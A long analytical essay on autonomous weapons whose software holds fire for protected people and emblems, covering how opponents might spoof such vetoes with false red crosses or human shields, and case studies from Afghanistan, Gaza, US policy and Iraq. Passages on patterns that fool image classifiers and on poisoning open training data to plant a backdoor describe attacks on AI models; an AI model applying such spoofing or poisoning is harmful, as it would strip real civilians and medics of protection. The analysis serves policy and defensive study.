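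The 98% chance that a vehicle without a credential is military depends on the invented road having no ordinary civilian traffic. If 2,000 ordinary cars join it, only about 31% of the vehicles without a credential are military. The chance that such a vehicle is an ambulance drops below 1%, yet most of these vehicles are civilian. A missing medical credential therefore suggests that a vehicle is not a registered ambulance, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is a lawful target.

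It would be safer to use credentials to decide which vehicles need a closer look. The weapon could let vehicles with valid credentials pass and treat a marked vehicle without one as a reason to investigate before anyone considers firing.

None of this helps against real human shields, because authentication can establish who or what is protected but cannot stop anyone from exploiting that protection. If fighters force eight villagers to stand around a rocket launcher, a perfect identity check will confirm that all eight are civilians, which is what the fighters want. A hospital's certificate also remains genuine when gunmen move into the basement.

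### Referring the decision to a person

Hinck and colleagues suggest letting a human intervene in unclear cases, for instance when the database does not respond. A person should be most useful against patterns that fool only machines. An officer who sees soldiers in oddly printed jackets on her screen can overrule a classifier that has labelled them Red Cross staff. She has less advantage over the classifier in spotting a military vehicle convincingly painted as an ambulance, and none in recognising a real crowd of civilians, though she may be better at deciding how to respond to the crowd.

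Hinck and colleagues warn that the people under attack could use the delay to defend themselves and perhaps destroy the waiting weapon. A missile 30 seconds from its target leaves hardly any time to decide. On the invented road, one operator would need about 23 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 275 marked vehicles without an accepted credential.

The weapon also needs a working link to the operator, and Outlook India (2026) notes that jamming can interfere with radio communications. Some drones carry on without a link. The magazine describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the area and it then selected its target itself. Russia has not publicly confirmed this, but a weapon that can work this way could be out of contact when it detects a red cross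 that may not be genuine.

Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does when nobody answers. If it holds fire, an opponent can protect a depot with a false mark and a jammer. If it goes ahead, jamming could kill the patients in a real hospital. Hinck and colleagues also mention requiring a human to take part in every decision to abort. Unless the weapon waited for the answer, patients would be at risk whenever an operator was slow, distracted or out of contact.

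### Waiting, following and changing weapon

A weapon that holds fire may be able to circle, follow the target or use a smaller warhead instead of leaving. The ethical governor already includes some of these responses. Each reduces what the opponent gains from the weapon's refusal to fire.

The false emblem on the truck with the $200,000 cargo was worth $38,000 to the commander. Suppose a drone follows the truck and, 60% of the time, gets an equally good second opportunity where the emblem no longer helps. The emblem is then worth $15,200. That is still far more than the paint costs, so following the truck will not stop the cheating by itself, but it may recover many of the targets.

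Delaying a strike and changing the munition are the only technical measures here that do much about real human shields. A drone can wait until the villagers leave the launcher, or an operator can choose a munition that would destroy it with less risk to them. Waiting also reduces the benefit of holding people there, although a commander might respond by holding them longer. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, waiting may get people in the town killed instead.

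Many weapons cannot wait, because a drone has limited fuel and a missile may only be able to steer away or destroy itself. A gun at a gate has even less time if a van with a false red cross is driving towards the guards. A barrier 100 metres down the road would allow more time, because someone could inspect the van before it came close, but it would also delay real ambulances and their patients.

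### Secret and random limits

An opponent who knows that a veto blocks any strike expected to kill more than five civilians needs only six hostages. Keeping the limit secret forces him to guess, and if it also changes from time to time, what he learns by sending out test vehicles goes out of date. But if he is unsure of the limit, he may take more hostages than he needs.

Choosing the limit at random has the same drawback. Suppose the software picks a whole number from three to seven before each attack. Six hostages would stop the strike only 60% of the time, so a commander who wanted to be sure of stopping it would take eight. The random limit would also let some strikes kill six or seven people. If seven deaths would be excessive for that target, drawing seven at random would not make the strike lawful. The designer could stay within the law by restricting the range to three to five, but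 then six hostages would always stop the strike again.

Ignoring some red crosses at random is no better. If a weapon ignored one mark in five, a false emblem would work 76% of the time instead of 95%, and its value to the commander would fall from $38,000 to $30,400. But 19 of the 95 ambulances with detected marks would lose their protection. Inspecting one marked vehicle in five at random would be much better. It would reduce a false emblem's success rate by the same amount, provided that inspectors always recognised a false mark, and no ambulance would lose protection. An opponent who cannot predict which vehicles inspectors will choose has to worry about all of them.

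### What to keep secret and what to publish

Secrecy makes it harder to design patterns that fool a model, but it also hides mistakes from everyone who might report them.

Galliott and Scholz want global access to MinAI's code and data, including pictures and video of Red Cross emblems in realistic settings. They argue that outside testing would make the software more robust, that poorer states could afford it, and that companies that left it out of their weapons would face moral pressure. They knew that a pattern might make a seeker detect a red cross that people could not see, or miss a real one, but in 2018 they were reassured by tests in which detectors still recognised altered stop signs. Other researchers have since fooled detectors, which makes outside testing more valuable but also makes it riskier to give opponents the model.

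Hinck and colleagues suggest collecting training material from internet videos, video games and films, but warn that an opponent could plant manipulated examples in this open data to create a backdoor.

Some information has to be public for the veto to protect anyone. A soldier who wants to surrender to a drone needs to know which gesture it recognises, and a clinic needs to know how large to paint its cross. States could publish these rules along with test pictures and failure rates, but withhold the trained model, its thresholds and a second set of test pictures. Independent laboratories could examine the withheld parts under confidentiality agreements. Outsiders would get less than Galliott and Scholz want, but they could still find many ordinary failures, and opponents wouldn't all have a copy of the model to practise on.

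Certificates avoid most of this conflict. Revealing how a digital signature works doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on keeping the signing key secret. An image classifier has no equivalent key, and an opponent who obtains a copy can test patterns against it until one works.

### The November 2026 review conference

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity.

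Nothing in that account suggests that the conference discussed deceiving such weapons, and the preparatory work had paid the subject little attention. The experts' provisional draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention spoofing, perfidy or protective emblems. The group adopted its final version in September 2026, and its chair does not mention deception when summarising that version in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, so the December draft is only a guide to what states accepted.

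Some of that wording would still affect how armies could respond to cheating. Under the draft, states would ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. A fleet could then hardly start disregarding red crosses on its own after a run of false ones. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. This might delay an update that counters a new trick, but it could also catch an update that endangers real ambulances. The draft also calls for realistic simulations of a weapon's use, but does not specify that they include an opponent who tries to trigger a false refusal.

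The ICRC (2026) wants any binding instrument to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, rather than a house that becomes a target because fighters are using it. Under these limits, a fighter would gain nothing from wearing civilian clothes or faking surrender when facing an autonomous weapon, because it could not target him anyway. But he could still paint a red cross on a tank or force civilians to stand around it.

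## Whether exploitation leads armed forces to loosen protections

Every defence against a false red cross takes money or time, or sacrifices some genuine protection. An armed force that is tired of being tricked has the easier option of making its weapons hold fire less often. In their Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei warn that exploitation could push states to do this.

They base their warning on the compliance paradox, which is that systems that faithfully respect protected status are more vulnerable. They argue that if the law did not ban the exploitation as perfidy, states would have a powerful incentive to degrade or disregard protective signals in automated systems. For this point about incentives, they cite Heather Roff's 2016 work on deception in cyberwar.

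White, Kwik and Velenczei give a reason to expect armed forces to loosen protections, but they do not test this prediction against past wars. They use it to argue for a broad reading of the ban on perfidy. But an officer whose drones keep sparing ammunition trucks marked with crosses has much the same reason to change the settings whether or not the crosses are legal. A ban reduces the pressure on that officer only if it makes opponents cheat less, or if punishing those who cheat seems better than changing the weapon.

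Loosening protections would also give the opponent less reason to cheat. The defensive software that Kwik and Wiese imagine in their Lieber Institute article disguises a network as the ICRC's because its opponent obeys the law. The disguise would achieve nothing against an opponent that attacked the ICRC anyway. A state that stopped respecting an emblem might therefore see fewer false ones and conclude that its policy had worked, even though people with genuine emblems would have lost their protection.

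### How a force could loosen a veto

| Form of loosening | Example | Who loses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bar for recognising protection | The weapon spares a vehicle only if it is 90% likely to be an ambulance, instead of 50% | Ambulances that the sensor cannot identify with enough certainty |
| Larger permitted civilian toll | The limit rises from five expected deaths to 20 | People who live near a target or whom the enemy holds there |
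| Rule switched off for a mission | Commanders disable the prohibition on attacks near landmarks | Everyone near a landmark until the mission ends |
| Routine overrides | Two officers approve nearly every request to fire against the governor | Anyone whose presence triggered the veto |
| Removal | The next version of the weapon has no veto | Everyone the veto would have detected |

Small changes to a weapon's settings can have large effects. On the invented road with 100 ambulances and no false marks, a marked vehicle had an 84% chance of being an ambulance. If the weapon held fire only when that chance was at least 90%, every ambulance on the road would lose its protection, even though no one had cheated.

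A force under pressure to loosen the protections in Arkin's ethical governor would probably lower the certainty thresholds first, because commanders already set them for each mission. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the force could still truthfully say that its weapons had a system that could block strikes.

A force can also loosen a veto without changing its rules, by giving it worse information. A limit of five expected deaths protects few people if the software estimates the number of residents from old records.

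Teaching a classifier to reject a printed pattern that no real ambulance carries is not loosening, because no patient loses protection.

No public account clearly describes a fielded weapon that itself holds fire to protect civilians, so nobody can yet observe whether exploitation leads armies to loosen that protection. The nearest evidence comes from rules on when human officers must hold fire. To support the claim that exploitation caused a rule to be loosened, a case should show opponents exploiting the rule before it changed, officials responding to that exploitation, and no other event that would have led to the same change.

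### Afghanistan: stricter rules despite fighters in villages

In early 2009, pilots supporting foreign troops in Afghanistan already had to escalate gradually before an air strike, for example by flying low or firing marking rockets. General David McKiernan, who then commanded the American and NATO forces, had also ordered officers to minimise the need for deadly force. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, went further. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths* (2009) reported that his troops would not fire on buildings where insurgents might be sheltering among civilians, unless Western or allied forces were in imminent danger. Troops who could safely move away were to do so, even if the insurgents escaped.

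A reporter asked McChrystal's spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, whether this would encourage insurgents to take cover behind civilians. "They already are," Smith replied, adding that insurgents fired from villagers' houses to make foreign troops escalate the fight inside the village. When McChrystal released the directive in July, the American military's news service described the same tactic in Garamone (2009), *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*.

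Commanders therefore tightened the rule while openly acknowledging that their opponents exploited civilian presence. They did so mainly because civilian deaths were eroding Afghan support for them. According to United Nations figures in the Los Angeles Times article, 64% of the civilians killed by American and Afghan government forces in 2008 died in air strikes. In May 2009, an air raid during a long firefight in the village of Garani killed at least 26 more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that US Central Command judged the strikes lawful but recommended making it a fundamental part of success to avoid civilian casualties when there was no direct or imminent threat.

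British forces also showed restraint in the same war. Royal Air Force commanders told the aviation publication AIN that McChrystal's change had brought NATO's rules into line with strict procedures the British had long used (*ISAF adopts UK air rules*, 2009).

McChrystal later restricted night raids, again because of their effect on Afghan opinion. In DVIDS's *Command Issues New Rules for Night Raids in Afghanistan*, he calls the raids effective and valuable and says they had directly affected few Afghans, but that nearly every Afghan he spoke to had named them as the greatest irritant. He told commanders to explore all other feasible options before raiding a home.

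Smith's answer suggests why exploitation did not lead to looser rules in 2009. If insurgents want foreign troops to bomb a village, an army that responds by bombing more villages helps them. Schmitt's view that most users of human shields seek publicity implies the same. Exploitation pushes armed forces to loosen a rule when it helps their opponents survive, but can push them to tighten the rule when their opponents gain from civilian deaths.

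McChrystal's exception for troops in danger also made the rule easier to keep. There would be more pressure to loosen a veto without such an exception, because soldiers who needed the weapon's protection could die each time it held fire.

### The 2010 directive and the complaints from troops

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal's directive on 1 August 2010. Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight* notes that some troops had by then complained that the restrictions made it harder to pursue the Taliban. If exploitation was going to lead commanders to loosen the rules, they were likely to do so when the directive was replaced.

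The summary that the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force published (ISAF, 2010) kept the central restriction that an officer approving an air strike or artillery fire had to determine that no civilians were present. An officer who could not assess the risk could not approve the strike, except under two conditions relating to danger to NATO or Afghan forces. The summary did not let officers assume that a building was empty because an earlier strike had damaged it.

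Petraeus relaxed the rules in one respect, by barring subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions without his approval. He also put more emphasis on the right and obligation of self-defence. Both changes addressed the troops' complaints better than they addressed the Taliban's tactics, and military officials acknowledged that most of his directive repeated McChrystal's.

Troop risk and exploitation are hard to separate as causes of soldiers' complaints about restrictions. A patrol under fire from a house may be in danger partly because the fighters chose a house that aircraft would not bomb, in which case exploitation contributed to the danger that led to the complaint. But soldiers would also want air support against fighters in an empty field, so a complaint does not by itself show that exploitation caused it.

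General John Allen revised the directive again in 2011, and ISAF (2011) presented him in its announcement as committed to preventing civilian casualties caused by either side. The priority had thus remained through two changes of command since McChrystal, although insurgents were still fighting among the population.

Afghanistan is strong evidence that exploitation does not always, or even usually, make armies loosen protections, but it is weaker evidence about wars where winning over the local population matters less. McChrystal wanted to measure success by the number of civilians protected from violence, which few commanders in a war between large armies would do.

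### Israel after 7 October 2023

The clearest recent case of loosening began at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel that killed up to 1,200 people. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) describes an order that gave mid-ranking officers much more freedom to approve strikes in Gaza. It draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

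| Rule | Before 7 October | From 7 October | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians an officer could endanger in one strike | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20 | From 5 November, special permission to endanger more than 10 when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Main targets | Senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers | Also the lowest-ranking fighters | None reported |
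| "Roof knocks", small warning strikes | Standard for targets believed to hold ammunition or tunnel entrances | Optional, and rarely used | None reported |

On 8 October the high command also ruled that all strikes combined could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Officials described the limit as a precaution, but Schmitt told the Times that officers might take it as a quota they had to reach. The army removed the limit two days after setting it.

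Senior Israeli commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The Israeli military says its forces have consistently followed the law.

The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, illustrates the change. When Israel attacked his home in 2014, it telephoned neighbours and fired a warning projectile at the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. According to his brother, the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family.

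Officers also relied on weaker estimates of how many people were inside a building. They often assumed that it had emptied at the same rate as the surrounding neighbourhood, which they judged mainly from phone use. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a house in a largely empty area, where this method would have suggested only a handful of people. Two survivors said 52 were sheltering there and at least 42 died. If officers used that estimate, even the prewar limit of five might not have stopped the strike.

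### Why Israel changed its rules

The Israeli army told the Times that the war was unprecedented because of the scale of Hamas's attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians, and the tunnel network. It said these factors affected its choice of targets and its ability to take precautions. This is the most direct official support in any of these cases for the claim that exploitation loosens protections.

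But the army gave that explanation more than a year after the order. A senior officer who answered questions about the order itself said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. Israeli leaders also feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon.

The timing fits the officer's explanation better. Militants in Gaza had used civilians for protection long before 2023, as they did at Beit Hanoun in 2006, and the army had kept its stricter limits through several wars with Hamas. It changed them suddenly, on the afternoon of the Hamas attack on Israel, so exploitation cannot by itself explain the change.

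The presence of civilians around the targets may have led the army to raise its limit on endangering civilians further than it otherwise would have. Israel now wanted to attack tens of thousands of low-ranking militants, many of whom lived with their families, and a limit close to zero would have prevented many of these attacks. Ynet, summarising the investigation, says the army raised the number of civilians it could endanger in order to expand its pool of targets. In this account, the army changed the rule to pursue its new aims and needed such a high limit because there were civilians around the targets.

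Even that presence was not always exploitation, since a fighter who sleeps at home may not be using his family as shields. The new rule exposed the family to the same danger whether he was or not.

Speed and anger are further explanations. The air force used up much of its prewar list of carefully researched targets within days, and officers came under intense pressure to find more. Checking a building thoroughly could take over an hour, and warning the residents would have given a militant time to leave. Five senior officers used the slang term "harbu darbu" to describe a mood in favour of attacking without restraint. Their accounts support the view that revenge influenced how some officers applied the rules, but do not establish that it motivated the order.

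Israel began tightening some limits in November 2023, amid a global outcry and as it tried to conserve ammunition. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes endangering more than 10 civilians, except those aimed at the most senior Hamas commanders. The limits remained looser than before the war. In October 2024, Israel was still accusing Hamas of storing munitions in a hospital compound, so it cannot have tightened the limits because it believed exploitation had ended.

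### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Protections can weaken even when officials hardly mention exploitation. In 2022 the Pentagon formalised its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which placed specialists in regional commands to help officers understand who lived near their targets. Some of the specialists challenged proposed strikes. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

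Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had one civilian harm reduction specialist left when the war with Iran began in 2026. ProPublica says it had started with 16. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relying on reporting by The Intercept, puts the original number at 10.

According to current and former officials, Hegseth considered the focus on civilian safety "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He polled senior commanders in early 2025, expecting them to agree, but none wanted to eliminate the programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of attacking the wrong target. The Army's civilian leadership supported abolition because it considered the programme redundant. None of these reported reasons for abolishing the programme involves opponents exploiting American restraint.

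Hegseth attacked rules of engagement as well as staff, telling generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing" rules. Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* quotes him promising reporters "no stupid rules of engagement" during the war with Iran. These statements show his intentions, but they do not identify a specific rule that changed. The reports document the cuts to staff much better than any new instruction on when to fire.

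He has also said that Iran places military assets beside hospitals and schools, which comes closer to citing exploitation as a reason for the cuts. But the reported case for the cuts did not rest on this claim. Nor would it explain the strike on the school in Minab, since an initial examination found that Iran's military no longer occupied the building. American intelligence knew the site had become a school, according to defence officials, but the planners did not receive the information.

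The Pentagon describes the changes differently. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. A defence official claimed that Palantir's Maven Smart System provides a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. No test results accompany this claim, and it conflicts with the commanders' warning about mistaken targets.

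The same kind of cut could weaken a machine veto even if its code stayed the same and its rules looked as strict as before. People have to add new schools to its database, investigate its failures and test it against new disguises. If they lose their jobs, the veto becomes less reliable.

In April 2026, however, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and regional commanders supported him. An inspector general had found that the cuts might have violated laws protecting civilians. But Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat. The meeting was part of an effort the United States had co-founded.

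The American command responsible for boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific may have tightened a rule in 2026. It paused the strikes in late June, partly to evaluate its procedures and partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake. According to an inspector general's report quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, the command then revised its guidance to identify targets better. The command would not describe the changes or say whether concern about innocent people had prompted them. The article does not connect the changes with exploitation.

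### The British debate about human control

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

In this argument, as in the compliance paradox, restraint is a disadvantage against a less restrained opponent. But the official was not complaining that anyone had faked protected status, and an opponent could let its weapons choose targets without doing so. A weapon that chose its own targets could also still have a strict veto.

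Events in Ukraine come closer to exploitation. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. The jamming exploits the drones' reliance on a radio link, and armies respond by making the drones work without one. This is plausibly a case of an opponent's countermeasure weakening a safeguard. But the safeguard is human control, not a rule that the weapon hold fire to protect civilians, and armies would need the autonomy anyway to keep jammed drones working.

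The two pressures could reinforce each other. If an officer can check a suspicious ambulance, the force has an alternative to changing its rules. But the force has to choose settings in advance for a weapon that will be out of contact, and repeated tricks give it more reason to choose looser ones.

### Separating exploitation from other causes

If armies loosen protections because opponents exploit them, they would probably weaken only the protection being abused. If they mainly fear for their troops, they would probably make exceptions where hesitation could get soldiers killed.

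| Main cause | Protection most likely to weaken | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | The emblem, site or status that opponents abuse | Less abuse, or a better way to detect it |
| Troop risk | Restrictions on firing when soldiers are in danger | Safer positions or more time to respond |
| Speed | Warnings and slow checks | Fewer targets or more staff |
| Politics | Rules or offices that leaders oppose | New leaders or public pressure |
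| Revenge | Protection for the enemy's population generally | Discipline, or less anger |

Israel's order counts against exploitation as the main cause of the loosening. The army alleges that Hamas uses medical facilities, and if that allegation had driven the change, the rules protecting such sites would have been an obvious place to start. Yet officers still needed senior approval to strike too close to a school or health facility, while they gained more freedom to endanger civilians around ordinary homes. This evidence is not decisive, because senior commanders regularly approved the sensitive strikes too, and an approval requirement gives little protection when approval is almost always granted.

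The other parts of the order fit several explanations. Dropping warnings saved time, but it also made strikes more likely to catch their targets. The limit on endangered civilians tightened as Israel went from firing an average of nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. That is consistent with less demand for speed, but also with foreign pressure and a shortage of ammunition. The November limit exempted militants who posed an imminent threat to infantry, which suggests that the risk to troops also mattered.

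In Afghanistan, risk to troops explains the main exception and much of the 2010 change in emphasis. Politics is the best-supported explanation for the American cuts, since commanders objected on military grounds and a civilian leader who had long opposed such restraints overruled them. Exploitation cannot be isolated as the cause of a looser rule in any of the cases.

Legal doctrine offers slightly stronger evidence that exploitation leads to looser protections. In defending the Pentagon's 2015 manual, Dunlap argued partly for loosening protections because armed groups exploited them. But under the 2016 revision, commanders were to count people forced to act as shields when weighing expected civilian harm, even though armed groups were still using them.

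Public records could exaggerate the role of human shields in decisions to loosen protections, and miss the effects of sensor spoofing altogether. A government accused of killing civilians has a reason to blame the enemy's use of shields, even if it loosened its rules for another purpose. A force whose weapons kept sparing falsely marked trucks would have a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it would reveal that the trick works.

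Machines may also respond differently from the officers in these cases. A trick and the update that counters it can both spread quickly across a fleet of weapons, whereas Petraeus had to explain his directive to thousands of soldiers. But a force that loses only an unmanned drone has less reason to loosen its veto.

Armies could produce much better evidence by recording each time a weapon held fire, whether investigators later found the protected status genuine, and each change to the weapon's settings, with the reason for it. If armies loosened the settings only after confirmed abuse, and only for the signal that opponents had abused, the records would support the claim that exploitation causes loosening in a way that no case so far does.

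## Whether exploitation justifies loosening protections

None of the changes in Afghanistan, Israel or the United States shows that exploitation alone loosened a rule, but an army might still be right to loosen one for that reason. The argument for doing so depends on five claims:

1. Opponents exploit the veto.
2. The exploitation costs the side with the veto lives or victories.
3. Loosening the veto would reduce the exploitation.
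4. The gain would outweigh the added harm to civilians.
5. The blame for that harm would fall on the exploiter.

The claim about blame is an answer to people who would refuse to kill a hostage even if the results were good.

Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I would still forbid an army to ignore human shields, however good the results. But an army whose weapons hold fire more often than the law requires could loosen that restriction considerably and still comply.

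### Whether opponents exploit restraint, and what that costs

Fighters have exploited human restraint so often that someone will very likely try to exploit a machine's. Militants in Beit Hanoun escaped using women as cover, and the American command in Afghanistan said publicly that insurgents fired from villagers' houses.

Enemies exploiting the restraint of these weapons is still only a prediction, and evidence of one kind of abuse is of little use in judging another. An army that has faced human shields for years has a reason to reconsider how its weapons count civilians, but that experience doesn't justify making them ignore red crosses.

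War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the strongest claims about the harm that restraint can do. Critics say that restraints beyond the legal minimum will make troops hesitate, get soldiers killed and undermine the dominance that the United States needs to win a large war. A refusal to fire can certainly lead to deaths. If a truck with a false red cross delivers its shells, the soldiers hit by those shells are victims of the trick.

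But many refusals to fire have much smaller consequences. At Beit Hanoun, for instance, a group of militants escaped, but Israel did not lose the campaign as a result. To show that exploitation can prevent victory, critics would need an example of a war in which sparing targets changed the outcome.

### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Felter and Shapiro (2017) observe in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that it is unclear how much risk commanders must take with their own forces to limit harm to civilians. For example, a platoon under fire from a farmhouse could call in a bomb, which might kill the family inside, or storm the house and perhaps lose two soldiers.

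The case for using the bomb starts with what a government owes its soldiers, whom it sent there and may have conscripted. The family live in territory that the enemy controls, so the enemy has the first duty to move them away from the fighting. If it uses them as cover instead, a 19-year-old conscript seems to lose his life because the enemy failed in that duty.

The case for storming the house is that the conscript has a rifle, body armour and comrades, while the family have none of these and took no part in the decision to fight. The law allows soldiers to kill one another but forbids them to attack civilians, which makes little sense unless soldiers are supposed to bear more of the danger. If a soldier's life always came first, an army could destroy every house before entering it, and the proportionality rule would no longer restrain it.

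Neither argument settles how many soldiers' lives a commander should risk to save the family. A moderate version of the first argument is compatible with proportionality, because a commander can count his soldiers' safety as part of the advantage he expects from the bomb, as long as he still gives weight to the family's lives.

The dispute matters less when the weapon is unmanned. When a drone holds fire over a village, only the drone is at risk, so its owner cannot cite soldiers' safety unless the fighters it spares go on to threaten someone. Soldiers' safety is a much stronger argument for a gun that protects guards at a gate. An army could reasonably allow that gun to fire in more situations than the drone, much as McChrystal's directive made an exception for troops in imminent danger.

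If a launcher is about to fire rockets at a town, civilians are at risk on both sides. A veto with a fixed limit of five deaths might let the rockets kill 50 people in the town to save six beside the launcher. This is a good reason to replace the fixed limit with one that depends on the target. But it would be just as good a reason if the six people lived there and the enemy had exploited nobody.

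### Why ignoring shields might not stop their use

Parks thought that an attacker who takes responsibility for human shields encourages their use. If the attacker ignored the shields, a commander who only wanted to save his launcher would gain nothing by collecting hostages. He might then leave the villagers alone, and fewer people might die in the long run.

Whether this works depends on what else he wants. Suppose the attacker would certainly destroy the launcher if there were no civilians around it. Let V be its value to the commander, r the chance that shields make the weapon hold fire, P what he gains from the civilians' deaths if it fires anyway, and c the cost of seizing and holding them. Using shields pays when

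r × V + (1 − r) × P > c

In an invented example, destroying the launcher is valued at 100 and the harm to the shields at 10. A weapon whose veto counts the shields holds fire 90% of the time, while one whose veto ignores them never does.

| What the commander gains from the deaths (P) | His net gain if the veto counts shields | His net gain if the veto ignores shields |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.5 | −5 |
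| 30 | 83 | 20 |
| 120 | 92 | 110 |

Parks's argument fits the first row, where the looser rule makes shielding pointless. In the second row, the commander gains less than before but still uses civilians as shields, and the weapon now kills them every time. In the third, he wants the weapon to attack, so the looser rule gives him another reason to seize civilians.

Schmitt's view that those who use human shields usually want publicity suggests that P is often substantial. P might also rise after the change, because an air force that has announced it ignores shields cannot easily call their deaths accidental.

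Even in the first row, the threat meant to deter the commander harms his hostages if he misjudges it. He has to learn that the rule has changed, and until he does, he will keep seizing civilians and the weapon will kill them.

Volunteer shields differ from forced ones because they choose whether to stand near a target. If an army announces that it will no longer count them as civilians, some will leave. The army would still have to distinguish those who stay from forced shields and bystanders, which a sensor cannot do.

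A commander who disguises fighters as civilians, displays false emblems or tricks sensors into detecting crowds that aren't there has no hostages at the target whose deaths he can use. If weapons ignored these signals, he would lose most of his reason to fake them, so the claim that loosening protections reduces exploitation is strongest in these cases. But the looser rule would also reduce protection for everyone who gives the same signals honestly.

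| Method of triggering the veto | Who is at risk if the weapon fires at that target | Who else the looser rule endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced shields | The hostages | Other people held or living near targets |
| Volunteers | People who chose to be there | Hostages and residents whom the weapon mistakes for volunteers |
| Fighters in civilian clothes | The fighters | Real civilians |
| False emblem | The people misusing it | Real medics and their patients |
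| Imaginary crowd | Whoever is really at the target | Real crowds |

### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq

The claim that the gain from loosening protections outweighs the harm depends partly on how many lives are saved and lost. If killing civilians leads to more attacks on one's own troops, a looser rule will get some soldiers killed while saving others.

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this with weekly figures from Iraq's 104 districts between February 2004 and February 2009. Their counts of civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that tracks them through media reports and hospital and morgue figures. For insurgent attacks, they used 168,730 incidents from Coalition military reports, having excluded attacks aimed at civilians or other insurgents.

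They could not simply compare violent districts with quiet ones, because fighting causes both civilian deaths and further attacks. Instead they relied on luck. Once they had allowed for how violent an area was, the number of civilians who died in a particular week depended largely on such things as the path of a ricochet or who was walking past a window. Their main model was, in simplified form,

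change in attacks = α × change in Coalition killings + β × change in insurgent killings + other factors

where attacks are per 100,000 people and the killings are those of civilians in the previous week. The other factors included population density, unemployment and the average level of attacks in each sectarian area in each half-year.

The estimates were 0.0027 for α and −0.0168 for β. Attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces therefore rose after the Coalition killed civilians, and fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking those forces. Future killings did not predict current attacks, which makes it less likely that killings and attacks were following the same trend.

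As a check, Condra and Shapiro compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. In this comparison, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). The median Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 people, so a typical incident led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks (2 × 0.16 × 2.77). The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

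The same calculation with α gives only about 0.015 extra attacks. Condra and Shapiro caution that the two methods use different samples and do not match exactly, but the results differ sixtyfold. The evidence that Coalition killings increased attacks is therefore much better than the evidence about how many attacks they caused.

The average increase came from the more urban districts, and the effect ran in the opposite direction in the others. In the main model, the results were also clearest in districts with no dominant sect or ethnic group.

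Condra and Shapiro's explanation for the pattern is that Iraqis who blamed the Coalition for a death were less willing to tell it where insurgents were hiding, so it caught fewer of them. Shootings and roadside bombs, which informers can help to prevent, became more frequent after the Coalition killed civilians, while rocket and mortar attacks did not. Condra and Shapiro had no access to records of tips, but Shaver and Shapiro (2016) later used newly declassified data in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* and found that tips fell after government forces inadvertently killed civilians.

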